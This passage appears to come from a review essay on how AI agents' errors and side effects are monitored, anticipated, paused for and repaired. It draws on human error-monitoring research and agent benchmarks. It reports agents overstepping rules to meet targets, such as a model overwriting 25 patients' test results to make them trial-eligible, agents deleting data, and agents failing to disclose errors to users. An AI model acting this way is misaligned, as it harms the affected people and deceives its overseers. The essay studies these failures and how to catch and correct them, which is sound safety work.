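| Best trained monitor | 23% | 4% | 0% | 73% | 7% |

All four language models in the table used reasoning. Eight others, seven with reasoning turned off, raised timely alarms in at most 15 percent of faulty episodes. Each faulty episode accounts for about 4 percentage points, so the differences among the four are not reliable. The gap between people and models is clearer, since people distinguished faulty episodes from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for the best language model.

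The trained monitors learned from more than 17,000 labelled episodes. In a larger test, two of them gave higher scores to steps with errors than to other steps, but raised no alarm for at least 98 percent of errors before the task ended. This is probably because errors were rare in the training data, so predicting low probabilities kept the loss small, and few scores reached the alarm threshold of 0.5.

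The error most like a side effect was putting an unrelated item into the container, plate or tray used for the task. The best of the trained monitors missed eight of nine such cases in the larger test. A planning program that knew the formal goal of each task also did poorly on these errors, because the person could still achieve the goal. It raised false alarms in 62 percent of correct episodes, since people often complete a task correctly without taking the shortest route.

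These are simulated human errors, so they don't show how well the same monitors would catch AI agents' errors. In a small review, two experts judged 10 of 12 generated errors plausible.

### Foreseeing harm from the first steps

To block a harmful action, a critic has to recognise it in advance. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this with 1,000 synthetic trajectories, half of which lead to an unethical act. The monitor receives only the steps before that act, each of which looks acceptable on its own. For example, an agent handling university admissions revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors, to prepare for favouring candidates it has already chosen.

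The main measure, F1, combines the hit rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

Two small models scored 0.67, the same as flagging every trajectory would score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.82, and people scored 0.91 after the researchers removed annotators who had scored below 0.3. When only 8 percent of trajectories were unethical, GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31 percent of the unethical ones. Gemma 3 27B missed 14 percent, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false.

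Turning on reasoning lowered the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.80 to 0.59. In their written reasoning, Qwen3 models tended to examine each step separately or to accept anything that looked like a formal procedure. Reasoning helped in HelpMeOut, where the monitor had to judge the latest action, so the value of reasoning seems to depend on the task.

All the unethical trajectories have a hidden aim, and monitors did better when the early steps closely fitted that aim. An agent that causes a side effect by accident isn't preparing for it, so its earlier steps may contain no sign of it. The agent in the disk-space example listed some folders and chose a large one, as it would have if the deletion had been safe.

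### A critic modelled on human metacognition

Sun and colleagues built a monitor for agents that search the web. They based it on the idea that people use a fast system to detect conflict and prediction errors, and a slower one to reflect on them.

The fast part compares two kinds of entropy. Searching entropy measures how widely the retrieved documents differ in meaning, and reasoning entropy is the average entropy of the tokens in the agent's reasoning. The monitor learns from successful runs how much reasoning entropy to expect:

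expected reasoning entropy = a × searching entropy + b

The critic flags a step if its actual reasoning entropy differs from the expected value, a × searching entropy + b, by more than two standard deviations. With invented values of 0.3 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.1 for the standard deviation, documents that mostly agree might have a searching entropy of 0.2, which gives an expected reasoning entropy of 0.26. An actual value of 0.55 would then trigger the slow part. If the documents conflicted and had a searching entropy of 1.2, the expected value would be 0.56, so 0.55 would be normal and 0.2 would look overconfident.

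The slow part is a critic that reads the flagged step together with four similar steps, two from past runs that succeeded and two from past runs that failed. GPT-5.2 had summarised what each past step did well or badly. The critic decides whether the agent has made an error and, if so, suggests a correction.

For the strongest of three agents, the full monitor raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 57.0 to 63.2 percent. An ordinary critic that ran at every step raised it only to 58.6 percent. The next table shows the results on one benchmark when the researchers removed parts of the monitor.

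| Version | Tongyi-DeepResearch | MiroThinker | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 51% | 21% | 5% |
| With an ordinary critic | 55% | 24% | 22% |
| Full monitor without past runs | 53% | 23% | 23% |
| Full monitor without searching entropy | 57% | 24% | 25% |
| Full monitor | 62% | 26% | 29% |

Without the past runs, the monitor did about as well as the ordinary critic, even though it still had its fast and slow parts. Much of the improvement therefore seems to depend on having relevant examples, which a developer could give to any critic without knowing about the brain. Sun and colleagues didn't report testing an ordinary critic with the same examples, which would be the most direct way to separate the effect of the examples from that of the fast and slow parts. The benchmark had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

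The two-part design saves time, since the full monitor made runs only 3 to 7 percent longer, compared with 12 to 22 percent for the ordinary critic. Comparing the agent's uncertainty with its evidence is also a reasonable improvement on using entropy alone, but the measure requires retrieved documents and was tested only on finding correct answers. It wouldn't have helped with the disk-space deletion, where the agent was confident and nothing it had read conflicted.

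Examples from past runs also helped critics find the step where a task went wrong. On one set of failed runs by groups of agents, GPT-5 identified the exact step in 14 percent of cases without examples and 51 percent with examples from a different set. On a set built by hand, examples raised its accuracy from 19 to 29 percent, so it still usually chose the wrong step.

### Recognising a harm after causing it

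Critics may be useful even when the agent could recognise the harm itself. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to reach a performance target. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' test results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them with values that made the patients eligible.

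Each of 40 scenarios had two versions. In one the target was required, and in the other it was only encouraged. Four models judged the runs, excluding any model's verdict on its own runs. The share of runs with a serious violation ranged from 0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20.

Li and colleagues then asked each model, in a separate prompt, to judge its own runs. Each of the 11 models with violations recognised between 61 and 96 percent of its own as unethical, for a total of 247 out of 298. The published rates also allow false alarms to be calculated for the three models that served on the panel. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together flagged 91 of their 101 violations and only 1 of their 137 other runs.

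That is excellent for a monitor, but the panel consisted of language models using the same scoring guide, and no human checked its verdicts. If the models share blind spots, their agreement overstates their accuracy. The panel members with violations also rated 2.5 to 5 percentage points fewer of their own runs as violations than the other judges did.

The results suggest that a model can have the ability to recognise a harm without using that ability to guide its actions. The agent might never have considered whether the action was acceptable, in which case asking it to do so before each write could help. Or it might have known that the action was wrong and continued anyway, as the Replit agent may have done, in which case asking wouldn't be enough. The later verdicts don't show which happened.

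The judging prompt also made violations easier to recognize. It asked directly about unethical behavior, said that putting the target ahead of the rules counted as a violation, and included the results of every action. While working, the agent had the rules, but it was also under pressure to meet the target and had no separate prompt to judge its actions. Because the verdicts came after the runs had ended, they don't show whether the models would have given the same answers just before acting.

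In the clinical trial example, the judge also had access to the rule, the original test results and the command that overwrote them. Many accidental side effects, like the disk-space deletion, would be harder to recognise because the trajectory contains no such evidence.

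## What happens after an error is noticed

Noticing an error only helps if the agent or somebody else can still act on it. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) describes a 1985 railway accident in France in which nobody could. A traffic controller sent a train onto a single-track line on schedule, although a late train was still coming the other way. The controller realised the error almost immediately but had no means of contacting the driver, and 35 people died in a collision that a radio would have been enough to prevent.

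### How people respond to their own errors

The fastest response to an error is to correct it. In an experiment that Vidal and colleagues cite, people took an average of 179 milliseconds to correct a wrong response, compared with 382 milliseconds to make an ordinary correct one. Muscles become active at least 70 milliseconds before a key press registers, so the correction must have begun within about 110 milliseconds of the error. People also stop some errors partway. In some trials, muscle recordings show the wrong thumb starting to press, then stopping before the correct thumb responds.

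People also tend to respond more slowly after an error, which psychologists call post-error slowing. Matthew Crump and Gordon Logan, who ran the typing experiments with altered text, distinguish between preventing the next error and correcting the last one. Slowing might do either, by making the next response more careful or by leaving time for a correction. Side effects usually need correction, because an agent that becomes more careful after a harmful deletion has not restored the deleted folder.

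Researchers disagree about whether slowing down after an error improves performance. The traditional explanation is that people become more cautious and wait for more evidence before responding, which should make them more accurate. In some experiments they are, but in others their accuracy stays the same or falls. A rival explanation is that errors surprise people and briefly distract them from the task. *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment* describes evidence for this from tasks so difficult that correct responses are rare, where people slow down after correct responses instead of errors.

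Vidal and colleagues think both explanations are partly right. In one experiment they review, people were less accurate after an error if the next trial came quickly, but tended to be more accurate if it came later. A short disruption followed by a longer period of caution would produce this pattern.

Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, separated the effect of an error from the slowing that usually follows it. They trained people to press one of four keys at a fixed moment in each trial, and varied how long before that moment the symbol appeared. They then modelled accuracy as

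accuracy = β × F(t) + α × [1 − F(t)]

where t is the time since the symbol appeared and F(t) is the chance that the person has prepared a response by then. A person with a prepared response is correct with probability β, and a person without one guesses correctly with probability α.

When one trial followed another without a gap, β fell from 0.96 after a correct response to 0.91 after an error, which means that even with ample time, the error rate rose from about 4 to 9 percent. The extra errors tended to repeat the previous one, and participants showed no sign of needing longer to prepare. With a one-second gap, β fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. Adkins and colleagues suggest that slowing may be a useful response to this impairment, but their participants couldn't slow down, so the experiments didn't measure how much it would have helped.

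Whether people slow down after an error also seems to depend on the stakes. Fievez, Derosiere and colleagues (2022), in *Post-error Slowing Reflects the Joint Impact of Adaptive and Maladaptive Processes*, had people guess which of two circles would receive most of 15 tokens. A wrong guess cost 4 cents on one day and 14 cents on another. People slowed significantly after errors only when the penalty was low and they were responding hastily. Their accuracy improved in only one type of trial.

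A stronger error signal doesn't reliably lead to a larger adjustment. In *Single‐Trial Relationships Between the Error‐Related Negativity, Pe, Error‐Related Pupillary Dilation Response*, people with a larger average error-related negativity (ERN) slowed down more after errors, but the size of the ERN on a given trial didn't predict how much a person slowed afterwards.

This evidence only weakly supports making an agent generally more hesitant after an alarm. When Theron injected doubt into models' reasoning, the models abandoned sound steps as well as faulty ones. It would be more useful for the agent to pause at particular actions, when pausing is expected to do more good than harm.

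### When an agent should pause

Let p be the probability that the agent's next action is harmful. If the agent pauses before a harmless action, it wastes C, which includes the user's time and the delay. If it goes ahead with a harmful action, it causes a loss L that a pause would have averted. Therefore,

expected cost of pausing = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of going ahead = p × L

Going ahead costs more when p × L > (1 − p) × C. Rearranging this gives the rule: pause if

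p > C / (C + L)

In the disk-space example, suppose a pause takes 5 minutes of the user's time. If the agent plans to move the folder to another disk and the user could move it back in 10 minutes, the threshold is 5 / 15, or 33 percent. If the agent plans to delete the folder and rebuilding the billing data would take 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes, the threshold is 5 / 3,005, or about 0.17 percent. The agent should pause before the deletion even if the chance of harm is only 1 in 600.

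L includes only the loss that a pause would prevent. A user who has never heard of the billing program may approve the deletion even if the agent asks first. If a pause would reveal the problem only half the time, it has half the value, and the threshold doubles to about 0.33 percent. An agent therefore gains more from a pause if it searches the scheduled jobs as well as asking the user.

An action can also be reversible in principle but never reversed in practice, because nobody notices the harm or the repair fails. If q is the chance of a successful repair, U is its cost and D is the full damage,

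L = q × U + (1 − q) × D

With U at 10 minutes and D at 50 hours, the threshold is the 33 percent given above if the repair is sure to happen. If q is 0.9, L rises to 309 minutes and the threshold falls to 1.6 percent. Even a small chance that the repair won't happen makes an early pause much more worthwhile.

### Rare harms and the value of an alarm

To use this rule, the agent needs to know how likely harm is after an alarm. That depends on how common harmful actions are as well as on the monitor. If b is the share of actions that are harmful, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate,

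chance of harm after an alarm = h × b / [h × b + f × (1 − b)]

The table applies this to an invented monitor that flags 70 percent of harmful actions and 10 percent of harmless ones.

| Harmful actions in 100 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance of harm after an alarm | Chance of harm without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 55% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 7% | 0.3% |

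About 15 percent of runs in SABench contained an unauthorized write. The rate per action would be lower, because each run consists of many actions. The bottom row may be closer to ordinary office work.

At a rate of 1 in 100, the monitor wouldn't affect either decision about the folder. Even after an alarm, the 7 percent chance of harm is too low to justify a pause before moving it. The agent should pause to check before deleting it even without an alarm, because a 0.3 percent chance of harm is enough to justify it. With a five-minute pause, this monitor would change the agent's decision only for losses between about 70 minutes and 25 hours.

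A simple way to apply the rule is to pause before every action that changes stored data. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecAgent, a system that works roughly this way. A small model searches and reads freely, but the software holds its first state-changing action until a much larger model has reviewed the steps so far and either approved the action or replaced it. Wang and colleagues argue that reviewing earlier wastes effort on steps the agent could still discard, while reviewing later means the damage has already happened.

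SpecAgent completed 86 percent of simulated airline customer service tasks, the same share as the large model working alone, and took 126 seconds instead of 305. The small model alone took only 70 seconds but completed 80 percent. So reviewing every write can be fast enough to be practical. But the experiment measured task success, not how many side effects the reviews prevented.

### Repairing an error after it happens

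*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested what agents do when an error is already in place. It used 129 errors that ten open models had made during ordinary attempts at benchmark tasks: 38 from telecom and banking customer service with a simulated user (τ²-bench), 37 from sequences of scripted requests (BFCL), and 54 from the simulated apps in AppWorld. In one case, an agent had enabled roaming on the wrong phone line, and the tool had returned a success message.

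For each error, the researchers restored the environment and the conversation to the moment just after the wrong action. Twelve models then continued from that point with four levels of help:

- no help;
- a notice that an earlier action was a mistake;
- the location of the mistake;
- a description of the error with guidance on repairing it.

For a complete recovery, the agent had to correct the error, finish the task and leave protected data intact. In the customer-service tasks, it also had to meet the user's goal, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error. The table gives the share of runs in which selected models corrected the error, then the share in which they made a complete recovery.

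| Model | No help | Notice | Location | Repair guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% / 16% | 21% / 15% | 27% / 16% | 43% / 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% / 3% | 4% / 4% | 3% / 3% | 16% / 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 14% / 3% |
| All 12 models | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 11% / 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol did best, but it and GPT-5.4-mini didn't attempt the AppWorld errors. The overall rates also include errors that no agent could have fixed. Before testing the models, Dokme and colleagues had found a working fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 couldn't be fixed, and left the other 57 as unknown. On the 37 fixable errors outside AppWorld, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43 percent without repair guidance. If q in the earlier formula were 0.43, the threshold for pausing before moving the billing folder would fall from 33 percent to about 0.3 percent, close to the threshold for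 deleting it.

The notice identified the wrong action, as a perfect error detector would, but most models did little better with it. They still needed to know what the action had changed and how to reverse it, so better error detection alone would probably not have helped most of them much.

Thirteen of the fixable BFCL errors were unwanted changes to something outside the request, the type of error most like a side effect. Across the 12 models, agents corrected these errors in 1 of 156 runs without help and in 57 of 156 with repair guidance. Deletions were harder to repair. In AppWorld, agents restored a deleted record in only 2 of 60 runs, even with guidance and a known fix.

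Completing the task was a poor sign that an agent had corrected its error. Of 84 successful runs in AppWorld, 40 left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. Conversely, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the customer-service errors with repair guidance but didn't meet the user's goal in any of those runs. In BFCL, agents with guidance corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

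Some errors could not be repaired once they were made. The researchers examined 30 of the original BFCL runs step by step to find when a fix became impossible. They could identify an exact moment in nine runs, and in all nine it was the wrong action itself. In another 14, the error was still fixable at the end of the run.

In most SecondChance runs, the agent inherited another model's error. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own earlier output more leniently than another model's, so agents might do worse with their own errors. However, another model's unfamiliar history could be harder to continue than their own. The results therefore compare models on the same errors but don't directly measure how well each would repair its own.

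*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on their own errors. The agents operate a computer through its screen, and some can also use typed commands. They resumed long tasks that they had previously failed, starting up to 25 steps after the decisive error, with no warning about it. When resumed five steps after the error, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a problem in 44 percent of runs but completed none of the tasks. GPT 5.5 recognised a problem in only 27 percent of runs but completed 24 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Averaged across all six agents, runs succeeded 15.6 percent of the time when the agent recognised the error and 12.2 percent when it didn't.

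Some errors became easier to notice but harder to repair as more steps passed. The agents could see only the latest 20 screenshots, so the one that showed an error's cause dropped out of view between 20 and 25 steps after the error. Over that interval, GPT 5.5's recognition rate rose from 16 to 21 percent, but its completion rate fell from 26 to 19 percent. The consequences were more visible by then, but the agent had to infer their cause.

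Training can help models recognize errors. Hu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,577 examples that began with a real error and ended with a successful recovery. Its average recognition rate rose from 20 to 35 percent, compared with 24 percent after similar training on successful runs alone. It still completed few of the tasks it had previously failed.

### Errors that agents resolve without help

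Agents recover from many smaller errors on their own. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs in their dataset, ReInBench. Two language models annotated the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. Agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors identified (52 percent) without outside help. The typical recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though one recovery took 78.

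In a typical case, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site. Errors like this interfere with the task, so the agent soon has a reason to correct them. SecondChance and CUA-Recovery instead selected errors that were still uncorrected, which helps explain their much lower recovery rates.

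Recovery doesn't prove that the agent detected the error, however. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators found no point where the agent acknowledged the error or deliberately corrected it. For example, an agent might switch repeatedly between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product and move on. Continuing with the task ends the loop, whether or not the agent recognised it. (The annotators could judge only visible behavior, so some of these agents may have detected the error without showing it.)

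An agent that simply continues with its task is less likely to correct a side effect than an ordinary error. If it sends an unnecessary email or deletes a billing folder, the change doesn't block the task, so continuing won't reverse it. A high rate of self-recovery from ordinary errors is therefore weak evidence that an agent will correct its side effects.

Duan and colleagues also tried to predict, when an error occurred, whether the agent would resolve it alone. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their method identified 75 percent of the errors that remained unresolved, and 70 percent of its warnings were correct. They didn't test whether intervening on these predictions improved the results. Such a prediction could help avoid needless interruptions, but only where waiting does little harm. Even if an agent is likely to notice a wrong payment within two steps, the payment may already have gone through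 by then.

### Recovering from harm and telling the user

Undoing the last action is not always the best repair. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent posts a file of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of a private one. The agent deletes the message, checks who can still open the file, shares it in the right channel and explains the error to the people concerned. Even this repair can't reverse the exposure if a colleague has already read the file.

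The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons between written recovery plans to find out what people want from such repairs. People tended to prefer fast plans that focused on the immediate problem over more thorough ones. Communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in some settings, such as mental health support. Agreement between people who rated the same pair was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An agent therefore can't assume that every user would choose the same repair, which is a reason to consult the user when there is time.

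Li and colleagues trained a small model on the comparisons to choose among ten recovery plans. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that begin after an agent has caused harm. They estimate that people would prefer the resulting repairs about 67 percent of the time over those Claude Sonnet 4.5 made without the small model. But the study assumes that something else has already detected the harm.

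Without repair guidance, most models in SecondChance rarely told users about their errors. In customer-service runs on fixable errors, GPT-6.1-sol did so 74 percent of the time, but no other model did so more than 6 percent of the time, even after receiving a notice of the error or its location. Repair guidance, which included advice on when to involve the user, made disclosure much more common. Disclosure didn't always lead to a repair, though. With this guidance, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61 percent of runs but corrected it in none.

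Dokme and colleagues required agents to tell the user about an error but not to ask permission before fixing it. In a follow-up study with repeated runs, GPT-6.1-sol made 32 complete recoveries when it knew only the location of the error. Only two of these would have counted if the agent had needed to explain the error and get consent first. With repair guidance, 43 of 44 would have counted. Asking first took more steps but gave the user a chance to object, which matters most when the repair could itself have side effects.

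### What "in real time" has to mean

For a reversible action, noticing an error in real time means noticing it while a repair is still possible and reasonably easy. The agent might have a few seconds or several weeks, for example until a colleague relies on a wrong record, the evidence drops out of the agent's context, or its run ends. Checking soon after each change is safer than checking at the end, because later steps may build on the error.

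If an action is irreversible, the agent has to notice the problem before the tool call runs. Signals like the ERN and the Pe, which peak after a wrong response, would come too late. The closer human parallel is a person who starts to press the wrong key and stops. An agent can do something similar if the software holds the call while the agent predicts its effects and compares them with the user's request.

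Agents can sometimes gain time by choosing a reversible action. In the disk-space example, the agent could move the folder to another disk, which would free the same space without destroying the billing data. It should then tell the user which folder it moved and where, so the user can move it back if the billing run fails.
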